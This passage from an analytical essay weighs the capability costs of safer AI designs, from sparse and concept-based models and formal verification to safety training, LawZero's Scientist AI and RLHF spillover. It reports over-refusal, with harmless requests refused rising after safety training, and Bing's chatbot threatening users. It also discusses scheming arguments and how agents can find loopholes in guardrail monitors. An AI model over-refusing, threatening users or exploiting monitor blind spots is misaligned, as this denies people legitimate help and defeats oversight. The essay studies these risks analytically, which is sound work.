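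They then wrote 20 simple tasks about Python code and pruned each model to the smallest circuit that could still do the task. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of dense models that predicted text equally well. One circuit, which determines whether a string should close with a single or a double quotation mark, has 12 parts and nine connections. Another estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging over the brackets so far. From this, the team correctly predicted that a very long list would make the model misjudge the depth, and such lists caused the same error in similarly capable dense models.

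Gao and colleagues report that the sparse models that offer this clarity need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as comparable dense ones, both to train and to run. Much of the problem is that AI chips do most of their arithmetic in units that multiply solid blocks of numbers, and a few nonzero weights scattered across a large grid don't form such blocks.

The computation used to train leading models has recently grown roughly fourfold a year. If that continues, a design that needs 100 times as much computation to train would be a little over three years behind, and one that needs 1,000 times as much would be about five years behind. Producing each answer would also take a similar multiple of the computation.

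There is some evidence that scale helps. A larger network with the same number of nonzero weights was more capable and easier to interpret. But Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think training methods and software could be improved, but that such models are still unlikely ever to reach the frontier.

Their own plan is to use sparse models to study dense ones, with learned translations between the two. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be understood individually, far more than in dense models.

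The company Guide Labs has tried an approach that gives up less capability. Its February release post, *Steerling-8B* (2026), introduces a model with eight billion parameters. Just before the output, an added layer rewrites the model's internal state as a sum of concepts. About 33,000 of these have human labels, and the model learns roughly three times as many on its own. The sum also includes a remainder for whatever the concepts miss. Because the output depends on this sum, a user can see how much each concept added to a token's score and turn that concept up or down.

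Guide Labs' technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, followed in June. It reports that Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of the average of open models that used 2 to 16 times as much training computation. The shortfall is hard to interpret as an alignment tax because it combines the performance lost to the concept layer with the effects of less training, different data and an unusual way of generating text, in which the model fills in masked tokens a block at a time.

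Guide Labs also trained small models with and without the concept layer, which is a much better test. It concludes that the layer adds a small penalty that stays constant with scale. It describes the experiment as covering three orders of magnitude of computation, but the listed training budgets cover a narrower range. The plain models range from 6 × 10^18 to 10^20 arithmetic operations, a factor of about 17, and the concept models from 10^19 to 3.1 × 10^20, a factor of 31.

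Training Steerling-8B took 7.6 × 10^22 operations, 760 times as many as the largest plain models in the experiment, so the claim that it loses little capability relies on extrapolation. Its final prediction error was 2.72, somewhat worse than the 2.61 predicted from the small concept models. The smallest models also distort the comparison, because the concept layer makes up 89% of a network with 10 million parameters but only 4% of Steerling-8B.

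Fuller interpretability does seem to reduce capability. In a smaller trial, Guide Labs removed the remainder, so that the concepts had to account for everything, and the model lost enough capability that the company restored the remainder. In the finished model, labelled and unlabelled concepts together account for about 88% of the total size of the contributions to token scores.

In the main training run, scores on two benchmarks peaked about halfway through and then declined. One of them, a broad exam called MMLU, fell by roughly a quarter from its peak. Guide Labs traced the decline to a schedule that hid too much of the text during training, although that schedule had looked slightly better in small trials. Later, the labelled and unlabelled concepts began to overlap. A developer with a new recipe has few tested settings to copy and so makes such mistakes on an expensive run, but this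 part of the loss in capability should shrink with practice.

All of these performance figures come from Guide Labs, which has an interest in favourable results. In a forum thread about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, an outside commenter questioned the safety property itself, arguing that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable without those concepts driving its decisions.

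The sum addresses part of this objection, since each concept does add the stated amount to a token's score. But the sum explains only the last step. Most of the computation happens in the many earlier layers, which form an ordinary network and determine how active each concept is.

### Designs with formal guarantees

A mathematical proof would give much stronger assurance than a readable explanation. Guaranteed Safe AI, a framework that David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024, has three parts:

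- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable outcomes;
- a verifier, which proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, possibly only with a stated probability.

Suppose an AI proposes a schedule for a country's power stations. The world model calculates how much power each line will carry, and the specification forbids any line from exceeding its limit. The verifier tries to prove that the schedule meets the specification at every level of demand within a given range. If it succeeds, the operators use the schedule, and otherwise they keep the old one. The proof applies only to the world model, so if a storm brings down a line that is intact in the model, the grid may fail even though the proof is valid.

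How much capability such a system loses depends on how often the verifier rejects good plans, how long each proof takes and how much work the world model needs. Dalrymple and colleagues set out a research programme but did not measure any of these. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on the approach through its Safeguarded AI programme, whose intended uses include well-defined systems such as electricity grids.

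Guarantees already exist for some small systems with exact requirements. The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code match their specification. When its developers reported the result in 2009, the proof had taken about 20 person-years, including work on tools, and the kernel had taken about two. The kernel was about as fast as comparable kernels without a proof. In Leike's terms, seL4 had a huge development tax and almost no performance tax.

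Guarantees for neural networks are far more limited. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of experimental networks, each with 300 neurons, that advise drones how to avoid collisions. For example, they proved that a network would not give the all-clear in a certain range of situations with another aircraft ahead and approaching. That proof covers only the network's advice, not whether the two aircraft will miss each other.

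No comparable guarantee covers a general assistant, because nobody knows how to write "don't help this user deceive anyone" as a formula that applies to every possible text. Guarantees are still possible where a reliable checker exists, as for formal mathematical proofs and code with an exact specification. In those areas, a powerful, untrusted model can do the work and a small, trusted program can check it. This design may sacrifice little capability, because it uses the same models as everyone else.

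The lack of measurements also reflects how few people at the leading companies have worked on this. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, sorted 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Only two belonged to "safety by design", the category that includes formal proofs. Delaney and colleagues did not expect the companies to gain much more incentive to work on it.

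### Safety training in the current paradigm

A safer paradigm has to compete with conventional models that have been through safety training, which also reduces some capabilities. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT with human feedback in 2022, the model's scores fell on several older tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Mixing some of the original text prediction back into the training reversed much of the decline.

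A later, more systematic study by Lin and colleagues found losses in the same areas. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), the best remedy Lin's team tested was model merging, which combines the weights of different versions of a model.

The loss in capability also seemed to depend on model size. In 2022, Anthropic researchers reported that training with human feedback made small models worse on a range of tests but improved models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters on many of them.

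The loss of capability reappeared in models trained to reason at length. *Safety Tax* (2025) examined the common practice of training a model to reason and then training it to be safe. Reasoning training made the models less safe. Safety training restored safety but lowered accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks. Training on examples of direct refusal restored more safety than training on SafeChain, a dataset that includes reasoning about safety, but it also lowered accuracy more.

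*Safety Tax* concludes that the trade-off seems unavoidable when the two kinds of training happen one after the other. The 2025 survey makes inevitable loss part of its definition of the term, which rules out a negative tax.

Later methods are meant to protect reasoning during safety training. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several, including using shorter safety examples and freezing the parameters most important for reasoning.

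Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, train on both goals at once. At each step, their program calculates one adjustment to the weights for safety, *s*, and another for reasoning, *r*. If the two conflict, meaning that their dot product *s·r* is negative, it replaces *s* with

*s*′ = *s* − (*s·r* / |*r*|²) × *r*

The program removes the part of the safety adjustment that would undo reasoning. In a model with only two weights, suppose the reasoning adjustment *r* is (1, 0) and the safety adjustment *s* is (−0.6, 0.8). The program changes *s* to (0, 0.8), which keeps about two-thirds of the immediate safety gain and leaves reasoning unchanged. Reasoning is fully protected only when the steps are very small, so some loss can still build up during training.

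They tested the method on open reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 family. General ability here is the average of five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge:

| Model size | General ability before | General ability after | Safety before | Safety after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.94 | 47.39 | 30.98 | 82.66 |
| 7 billion | 65.50 | 64.82 | 44.03 | 92.80 |
| 14 billion | 73.35 | 73.84 | 65.80 | 94.28 |

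The new method improved capability at two of the three model sizes. Other safety methods did worse, and three of them lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's score by between 0.8 and 9 points. On the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, the new method lowered the MMLU score from 86.63 to 85.29. Any losses from the new method were small, with no clear trend across sizes.

The negative figures are fragile, though. One of the five tests is a mathematics competition with only 30 problems, so solving one more raises the five-test average by about 0.67 points. The 14-billion-parameter model's average rose by 0.49 points after training, but it solved one more competition problem than before, and without that problem it would have shown a small loss.

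The method also includes extra training in mathematics and coding, which the original models did not get. A fair comparison would use a model with the same extra training but no safety training. When Sun and colleagues left the extra training out of the 7-billion-parameter version, it scored 2.2 points below the original on one mathematics test and 9.6 points below it on one coding test. Safety training by itself probably still reduces capability somewhat, and developers can make up much of the loss by other means.

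The averages also leave out refusals of harmless requests, which users would notice immediately. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.7% of the harmless requests in three tests. Afterwards it refused 47.7%, or 22.3% with additional training designed to prevent such refusals. Ordinary users would see fewer refusals because the requests in these tests often resemble harmful ones, but a user whose request is refused gets none of the help the model could have given.

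### The costs side by side

| Design | Measure | Cost | Largest scale tested | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model with longer readable reasoning | Computation per answer at equal capability | Higher, depending on the models and task | OpenAI's models | OpenAI |
| Readable instead of latent reasoning, mathematics | Time spent reasoning | 2.5 to 6.9 times as long, with similar accuracy | 3 billion parameters | Fan and colleagues |
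| Readable instead of latent reasoning, programming | Overall throughput | About 8% lower, with similar accuracy | 1.7 billion parameters | Grau García and colleagues |
| Weight-sparse model | Computation at comparable capability | 100 to 1,000 times as much | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | Gao and colleagues |
| Concept-based model | Average benchmark score against open models with 2 to 16 times the training computation | Within about 10% | 8 billion parameters | Guide Labs |
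| Formally verified kernel | Labour | About 20 person-years for the proof | 8,700 lines of code | seL4's developers |
| General assistant with a formal guarantee | None | Unknown | None | Nobody |
| Conventional model with safety training | Average of five ability tests | From a gain of 1.5 points to a loss of 0.7 | 14 billion parameters | Sun and colleagues |
| Conventional model with safety training | MMLU score | Loss of 1.3 points | 671 billion parameters | Sun and colleagues |
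| Conventional model with safety training | Harmless requests refused | Rise from 4.7% to 22.3% | 7 billion parameters | Sun and colleagues |

Most of these researchers tested their own safer design, so they had a reason to find that it lost little capability. The latent-reasoning figures come from researchers with the opposite incentive, because they had built an alternative to reasoning in readable text.

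The drawbacks of safer designs can't simply be added or ranked. Points on a school mathematics test, MMLU, and the capability index that Demirer and colleagues used to study demand aren't equivalent. Leike's conversion into computing power doesn't give them all a common unit, because its rate depends on the task and it doesn't always work. A proof mostly takes work once, which a popular product can spread over billions of uses, whereas slow or inefficient reasoning takes extra time or computation on every answer.

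Two features combined may also reduce capability by more or less than the sum of their separate effects. Guide Labs claims that turning concepts up or down can replace thousands of safety-training examples. If so, a concept-based model might avoid some of the refusals and lost accuracy that Sun and colleagues measured. Two other features might interfere with each other and reduce capability by more than that sum.

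The designs also provide different kinds of safety. Sun and colleagues' training makes a model better at refusing harmful requests, but it doesn't let anyone inspect the model's goals. A weight-sparse model is far easier to inspect but may still comply with a harmful request. The designs with the smallest measured capability losses stay close to current methods, so their results are weak evidence of how much capability would be lost in a real change of paradigm.

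## Scientist AI: an attempt to build a safer and competitive alternative

Scientist AI departs further from how AI is built today than most of the designs measured so far, but it uses the same kind of neural network and raw data. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, launched the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to build it. He expects it to be at least as capable as conventional AI. If he is right, buyers won't have to give up capability for safety, though reaching that level would still take frontier work.

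Today's AI assistants learn to give answers people like. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that this trains them to choose outputs for their effects, which can lead to flattery and goals nobody intended. LawZero wants a system that reports what is probably true and has no preference about what happens next.

### How the design works

The central component, the Predictor, is a neural network that takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. For the statement "This drug lowers blood pressure," it might return 0.8.

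The process starts with software labeling the data. It labels almost everything people have written as a communication act, a record that a particular source said something at a particular time. Such a record can be true even if the claim is false. For example, the Flat Earth Society's website did say in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The software labels only direct measurements, proofs and the results of running programs as facts. In an April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that engineers could label whole databases at a time, so nobody would have to check each statement.

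During training, the Predictor has to explain why people said what they said. Whenever a source claims X, the Predictor must estimate the probability that X is true, and a second component, the Explainer, suggests other possible causes of the claim. Suppose a drug is equally likely to work or not, and an independent researcher would praise it 90% of the time if it worked and 20% of the time if it didn't. Her praise raises the probability that it works from 50% to 82%. A paid promoter who would praise it either way provides no evidence, but a conventional language model learns to imitate the promoter as well as the researcher.

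The ideal answer to each question is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that results from starting with a broad set of hypotheses, favouring the simpler ones, and updating correctly on all the data. Nobody can compute it exactly, but the training objective reaches its minimum only at the posterior, so lowering the objective should bring the network closer to it.

Training also ignores the consequences of answers, a condition that LawZero calls consequence invariance. Suppose a system forecasts a run on a bank, and the forecast frightens customers into withdrawing their money. Rewarding the system because its forecast came true would train it to cause what it predicts. Under LawZero's rules, developers can compare versions of the Predictor only on a fixed set of past data. They can add what happened at the bank to the data for a later model, but can't use it to choose between versions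 of the current one.

Finally, a guardrail controls whether the system releases an answer. Ordinary code queries the Predictor for the probability of a specified harm if the system gives the answer and if it doesn't. The code converts both probabilities to log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), and withholds the answer if giving it would raise the log-odds by at least a set threshold. If an answer raises the chance of harm from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, the log-odds rise by about 1.1, so the guardrail would block the answer at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 2.

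The same check can screen actions that another company's AI agent proposes. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, LawZero's immediate goal is to build such a guardrail for existing models.

### The safety argument

In July 2026, LawZero published its formal case, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson et al., 2026). The paper examines how likely training is to produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. It defines a Predictor as dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of a chosen harm by more than a set limit, compared with a system that never answers. The probabilities come from the ideal posterior, so the definition excludes hazards that the data don't reveal.

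They sort all possible Predictors into narrow bands by their loss, a score for how far their answers are from the posterior. Let *R* be the largest dangerous fraction in any band among randomly initialised networks, and let *C* be the most by which training multiplies that fraction within a band. Then, at every step of training,

P(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*

The proof is short. If the dangerous fraction is at most *C* × *R* in every band, it is also at most *C* × *R* in the whole collection. If *R* is one in a billion and training multiplies it by at most 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. If training can multiply it by a billion, the bound is 1, which rules nothing out.

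Showing that *C* and *R* are small is the hard part, and the paper argues for it but does not prove it. It argues that *R* is small because serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. In its example, a guardrail protects users of a mental-health chatbot. To let the chatbot seriously harm 100 people, the guardrail might have to misjudge 100 critical messages to each of them, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of Predictors make any given mistake and the mistakes are independent, the fraction that make all of them is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

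Bengio and colleagues offer this figure only as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. But a Predictor that never learned how gradual emotional manipulation works could make all 10,000 mistakes for the same reason. If 1% of Predictors have that gap in what they learned, about 1% are dangerous. Bengio and colleagues concede in the paper's appendix that dangerous Predictors may be much less rare if the relevant errors hardly affect the loss.

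The case for a small *C* is that nothing in training points towards harm, so only an accidental correlation could favour dangerous Predictors. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticised similar reasoning in a 2024 essay about whether AI will scheme against its developers. Some people expect it to because they think that, among the possible networks that do well in training, more scheme than don't. Belrose and Pope replied that, by the same counting, we should expect networks to memorise their training data and fail on anything new, whereas real networks generalise well. Training strongly favours some networks over others with the same training score.

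Their objection applies equally to counting arguments for safety. LawZero's *C* allows for such favouritism, but Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither *C* nor *R* can be calculated directly in practice. The theorem therefore doesn't yet give a probability for any real system, although in the interview Bengio called the risk astronomically small.

The full argument has other conditions as well:

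- training starts from a random network, not from an existing language model;
- nobody has chosen the data or the starting assumptions in order to steer the result;
- the ideal posterior would itself be safe behind the guardrail.

The third condition could fail even if the guardrail assessed every answer correctly, because small risks add up. Suppose each of 100 answers raises the log-odds of some harm by 0.1, and the effects add. Each increase is below a threshold of 0.5, so the guardrail allows every answer, but together they turn a 1-in-1,000 risk into a 96% risk. Bengio and colleagues suggest giving the system a total risk budget across its answers, and leave the details to future work.

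The theorem doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated mistakes caused by too little data, or agents built on top of the Predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, acknowledges these limits but also claims that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. The paper claims only that the same training conditions support both. In use, the guardrail creates a trade-off because it will sometimes withhold a harmless answer that the user needed.

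### Whether "true" means true

The Predictor also has to learn the right meaning of the factual label. Mathematics and programming provide plenty of verified examples, but psychology and politics provide hardly any, so the network has to carry the meaning over from the first two fields to the others. It might learn instead that the label means "a well-informed expert would say this". The two meanings almost always agree in mathematics, so training there would barely distinguish them. Where experts share a mistake, the Predictor would repeat it with confidence.

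In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described a general version of this problem, which they called eliciting latent knowledge. A model trained on human examples to answer questions may output what a human would believe, even when it has computed a more accurate answer.

Bengio and colleagues expect the Predictor to avoid the wrong meaning, because a single fact about the world can explain what many people say more simply than a separate fact about each speaker can. They accept that their design only partly solves the problem. One test they propose is to ask the same question in different wordings and languages. This would catch a Predictor that answers inconsistently, but not one that consistently reports expert opinion.

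### Capability from the same data

Bengio expects Scientist AI to be more capable than a conventional model that uses the same data and computing power. He thinks it will reason better because it has to assign each step a probability that is consistent with the others. He also thinks a model that learns causes will cope better with change, since the laws of physics stay the same even when the data look different.

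The July paper reports no experiments and describes what the labelling software must do without supplying it. It argues that relabelling loses no information. A user could in principle recover an ordinary language model's predictions by asking how likely each possible next word is. But this would match only the abilities a model gets from pretraining. Conventional agents get much of their skill from the reinforcement learning that follows, which consequence invariance largely rules out for the Predictor.

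The Predictor also never learns to play a conversational role. Training for such a role was part of InstructGPT's appeal, so the code around the Predictor would have to supply an equivalent.

The rules also limit how a company can improve its product. Software companies often give two versions of a product to different groups of users and keep the one that does better. Doing this with the Predictor would select it for the consequences of its predictions and violate the conditions of the safety argument.

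The system may also cost more to run. It can improve an answer by sampling several sets of explanations, estimating the probability of every statement in them and averaging the results. Five sets of four statements would take 20 estimates, and the guardrail would need at least two more. Conventional models also use extra computation for reasoning, so the difference might be small, but Bengio and colleagues give no figures.

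### Learning without acting

In the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen argued that any AI system that only predicts will lose to agents. His reasons were that an agent can do a job without waiting for a person, and that it learns faster because it can choose which data to collect and which calculations to run. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, raised a similar worry.

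Bengio replied that making predictions and choosing experiments are separate problems, and that a good predictor helps with both. Suppose two theories are equally likely, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about which is correct. An experiment that has the same result under both would remove none of it, while one that succeeds 90% of the time under the first theory and 10% under the second would remove about 0.53 bits on average. The Predictor's probabilities are enough to calculate this in advance, and a person or a separate program can then run the more informative experiment.

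This answer is good for science but weaker for practical skills. Wiblin pointed out that a year or two earlier, models with a great deal of knowledge still struggled to use a web page. Bengio would train the Predictor on records of what various agents did and what happened next. But a system working alone makes its own mistakes, and those records may not show how to recover from them. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time but can't recover from errors would finish only about 37% of 100-step jobs.

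LawZero could add these failures to the data for the next model. A conventional agent practises during training, so it can correct many such failures sooner. Many of the most useful records would presumably come from conventional agents, so the safer design would partly depend on the paradigm it is supposed to replace.

### Paying for a fair test

Bengio wants to test the capability claim cheaply before anyone trains a full-scale model. LawZero plans to train models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare them with conventional open-weight models with the same size and training data. It also plans to fine-tune larger existing models on the relabelled data, which should make them more honest if the idea works.

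| Route | Could the safety argument apply? | What it would show about capability |
|---|---|---|
| Small model from scratch | Yes, if it met the other conditions | How the two recipes compare at small scale |
| Larger existing model, fine-tuned | No | Whether a strong model keeps its abilities |
| Full-scale model from scratch | Yes, if it met the other conditions | Whether the design can compete at the frontier |

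It will be hard to measure how much capability the fine-tuned models lose. Bengio said LawZero had found that most open-weight models lose benchmark points after a little fine-tuning on anything, probably because their developers had fitted them too closely to the tests. A lower score therefore wouldn't show that the new objective caused the drop. LawZero could control for this by fine-tuning a second copy on ordinary data for just as long.

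When Bengio gave the interview, LawZero had raised about US$35 million from philanthropists, and he said that training a full-scale model from scratch would take billions. In September 2026, BetaKit reported that LawZero had secured C$300 million, a little over US$200 million, from the governments of Canada and Germany. The money will fund more researchers, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada, but it is still far short of the billions Bengio thinks he needs. He plans to use a proof of concept to persuade companies or governments to pay for the rest.

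A guardrail would be cheaper, but it isn't clear by how much. Bengio said that it needs less computing power than an agent because it specialises in predicting harm. But he also criticised today's small monitors because a smarter agent could find their loopholes. An honest guardrail could have loopholes too. Wiblin suggested that building a monitor as capable as the agent would double the computing cost, and Bengio agreed that this was roughly right. So a guardrail may have to keep up with the agent's capability even if it never competes for the agent's customers.

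### From predictor to agent

LawZero first became known for a system that would predict but never act. In a non-technical overview, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues at LawZero say that agency depends on intelligence, goals and affordances (the actions available to a system). They aim to make their system intelligent while limiting its goals and affordances.

By April 2026, Bengio was also working on an agent. He said that he had put too much emphasis on the non-agentic version, and that agents are "what the world is demanding and building". His agent would use the Predictor to estimate how likely each of many possible actions was to achieve the user's goal without causing harm.

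This restores the system's affordances but creates a new way to fail. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves one in 10,000 harmful plans. An agent that considers ten harmful plans will almost never find one that gets through, but an agent that searches 100,000 of them will find about ten. Bengio proposes using the same network as both agent and guardrail, and training it so that the agent doesn't search hard where the guardrail is unsure. That should help, provided the network can detect most of its own blind spots. He believes the mathematics can be extended to cover such an agent, but the July paper leaves agents out, and he said the agent version might take years.

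The competitiveness trap seems to apply to Scientist AI. Buyers want agents, so the promoters of this non-agentic design have started to design an agent. Bengio expects the agent to need about as much computing power as the best conventional systems. The published safety argument is for the non-agentic version, which fewer people want to buy.

A similar pressure affects the fine-tuning plan. Bengio accepts losing the mathematical guarantee because training from scratch is expensive, and he thinks the result will probably be fine anyway. If LawZero kept relaxing its conditions to keep up with competitors, the theorem might barely apply to the system that reached the market.

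Still, the move is partly a change of emphasis, since Bengio and his colleagues discussed building agents on top of the Predictor as early as 2025. An agent whose goals are written in readable code might also be safer than one whose goals are hidden in its weights, even without a theorem. And not everyone at LawZero measures success by sales. The Logic quotes a LawZero staff member as saying that they would celebrate if rival models became so safe that nobody bought LawZero's product.

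### Why companies haven't already invested

Wiblin doubted that Scientist AI would be more capable, because if it were, the leading companies would already be putting money and people into it. Bengio answered that the companies didn't really understand the proposal, partly because he hadn't yet published the mathematics. He also said they were so focused on short-term survival that they gave all their attention to small improvements in the current recipe. They had the money to try another one, he said, but that would also take people, new code and, above all, attention.

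Wiblin then described the choice as a leading company might see it. If it moved 20% of its staff to a new design and the design failed, it would fall behind its main competitor. Suppose the move would set the company back two months and have a 10% chance of producing a 12-month lead. The expected gain of 1.2 months is less than the two months lost, so the company refuses. A company that was already losing might take the risk. The lack of investment is therefore evidence that companies don't expect the move to be worthwhile, which is weaker than evidence that the design would be less capable.

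Bengio's first explanation should matter less now that the paper is out. If companies read it and still don't invest, either they found the argument unconvincing or his second explanation is the main reason.

The second explanation is a problem for LawZero's plan, which relies on those companies noticing a good result and paying to scale it up. Wiblin worried that the companies might lack the capacity to respond even to strong experimental results. Bengio shared this concern and thought the best LawZero could do was to produce evidence that was hard to ignore, while public concern about AI gave companies and governments more reason to look at it.

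## How work on a safer design can advance AI in general

If LawZero does produce results that companies can't ignore, the companies may not use them as Bengio hopes. One of them could take whatever makes Scientist AI reason well and build it into an ordinary agent. Copying of this kind is one of three ways in which the capability work in premise 3 could add to the danger, as premise 4 claims:

- rivals copy the capability gain and leave out the safety property;
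- the promoter's own systems raise the frontier, so the world reaches each level of capability sooner;
- the promoter's success attracts money and talent to AI in general.

Raising the frontier can be harmful even if the new system is safe, because customers can use it for dangerous work, including designing the next conventional agent. An honest predictor that was excellent at machine learning, for example, would be very useful to a company that trains agents.

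### Separability

How much rivals gain by copying depends on separability, meaning how easily they can take a design's capability gain without its safety property. Suppose a conventional model scores 60 on some test and a safer design scores 70. A rival removes the safety feature, retrains the model and gets 68. Eight of the ten points have survived, so separability is 80%. In general,

*s* = (stripped score − conventional score) / (safer design's score − conventional score)

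If the stripped version had scored 61, separability would be 10%, and a rival who wanted the other nine points would have to adopt the safety feature too. That would be a success for the promoter. When separability is low, the safety feature is itself the source of the capability. If the stripped version had scored 73, separability would be 130%. The safety feature would then be lowering the design's score by three points, so rivals would have a reason to remove it.

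Developers could measure how separable a design's capability gain is from its safety property by training models with and without the safety feature and comparing both with a good conventional model. Guide Labs has already trained small models with and without its concept layer to see how much capability the layer removes. This test would miss safety properties that depend on how people use a model. For example, a rival could train Scientist AI's Predictor exactly as LawZero specifies, then build an agent around it with no guardrail and keep the whole capability gain.

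Readable reasoning is a similar case. Models became better at mathematics when they wrote out their steps. Fan and colleagues trained LOTUS on such steps, and it kept nearly all of the accuracy without the readable text.

A promoter can also limit copying by keeping its methods secret. Secrecy is difficult for LawZero because it plans to persuade companies and governments by showing them that the design works.

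### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The best-known dispute about capability spillover concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and reinforcement learning adjusts the first model to produce answers that the second rates highly. Researchers worried about AI risk did much of the early work. One was Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020.

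In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano explains that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought it was impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. The more ambitious safety methods he had in mind, such as amplification, also needed this kind of training. He wanted to show that the simple version, RLHF, worked so that people would start on its harder problems. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) similarly says that Constitutional AI, the company's method of using written principles and a model's own feedback in training, would not have been possible without RLHF.

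RLHF also made models much easier to sell. InstructGPT was an early sign of this, and ChatGPT, which OpenAI also trained with RLHF, had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its release in November 2022.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued in the discussion of Christiano's post that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as roughly $10 billion of extra investment would have, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. He attributed at least half of that effect to RLHF. He also doubted that others would have developed RLHF soon, because Anthropic was the only other capabilities-focused lab with its own version, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI. DeepMind described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback, two months before ChatGPT, but this is poor evidence of independent discovery because Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the Sparrow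 paper, had earlier led OpenAI's work on RLHF for language models.

Christiano thought that RLHF mattered much less. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate highly rated answers and its successor, text-davinci-003, with RLHF. He considered the difference between them modest. He thought ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. In his view, people would have noticed soon anyway, perhaps when GPT-4 came out.

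Habryka concluded from Microsoft's Bing chatbot that the alternatives to RLHF did not produce a product anyone could sell. Microsoft had apparently trained the chatbot without RLHF, and soon after its release in February 2023 it was insulting and threatening users. But the claim about its training was an outsider's guess. Another participant pointed out that the chatbot repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not, which suggests that Microsoft had trained it badly.

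Habryka and Christiano disagreed less when they compared numbers. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, which made his $10 billion an increase of 2–5%. Christiano was willing to accept that, and guessed that withholding ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the extra money was aimed more directly at general AI than most investment was. Christiano's "wild" guess was that his own work on RLHF and early language models had sped up powerful AI by a few days.

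Christiano had also objected that people credit the same growth to too many causes. If ChatGPT, GPT-3, Microsoft's backing and better chips each get a large share of the credit, the shares add up to far more than the total growth. He later qualified this objection, noting that if 100 independent causes each move investment up or down by $10 billion, the standard deviation of the total is only $100 billion, because independent effects partly cancel out. So a $10 billion effect is not implausible just because many other things mattered.

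Most of the acceleration in dispute came from money and talent. Low separability would not have prevented it, because investors were reacting to a popular product and did not need to copy anything.

Developers of today's reasoning models also copied part of RLHF. They kept the reinforcement learning but often replaced the human judge with an automatic check of whether an answer is right. It is hard to tell how much RLHF helped, because reinforcement learning is decades older than language models. Still, RLHF gave companies practice in applying reinforcement learning to language models, and many safety researchers now want to replace the resulting training method.

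### H3 and Hyena

Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, seems less likely to advance AI in general because it doesn't directly improve the model. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic described induction heads, parts of language models that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came next. If a novel has mentioned "Mrs Dalloway" and the text has just reached "Mrs" again, an induction head makes "Dalloway" more likely.

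*Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao et al., 2022) used this finding to improve state space models, which compete with the Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading language models. A Transformer's attention mechanism compares every token with every other, so a text twice as long needs four times as many comparisons. A state space model instead carries a running summary through the text, and its computation grows only slightly faster than the text's length, but these models had been worse than Transformers at language.

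To find out why, Fu and colleagues used two puzzles related to induction heads. In one, a model must recall the letter that followed a special marker earlier in a sequence. Attention solved it every time, while two existing state space models managed 36% and 7%. The team concluded that the state space models couldn't remember what followed a particular event or compare tokens at different positions in the sequence. They designed a layer, H3, that could do both, and it scored 100%.

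The improvement carried over to ordinary text. These are the perplexities of models with about 125 million parameters, where a lower number means better prediction:

| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Earlier state space models | 24.0 and 24.9 |
| H3 | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 20.6 |
| H3 with two attention layers | 19.6 |

Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, including Bengio, generalised the design in *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023). Their 335-million-parameter model predicted text as well as a Transformer with 20% less training computation, and the new layer was about 100 times as fast as attention on texts of 64,000 tokens. Hazy Research (2023), the Stanford laboratory behind much of this work, said when it announced Hyena that the project would not have been possible without several earlier advances, including research on the inner workings of Transformers.

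In this case, the capability gain was almost completely separable from the safety work. H3 and Hyena use a description of what attention does, but neither is designed to be easier to inspect. The dispute is about whether the gain mattered.

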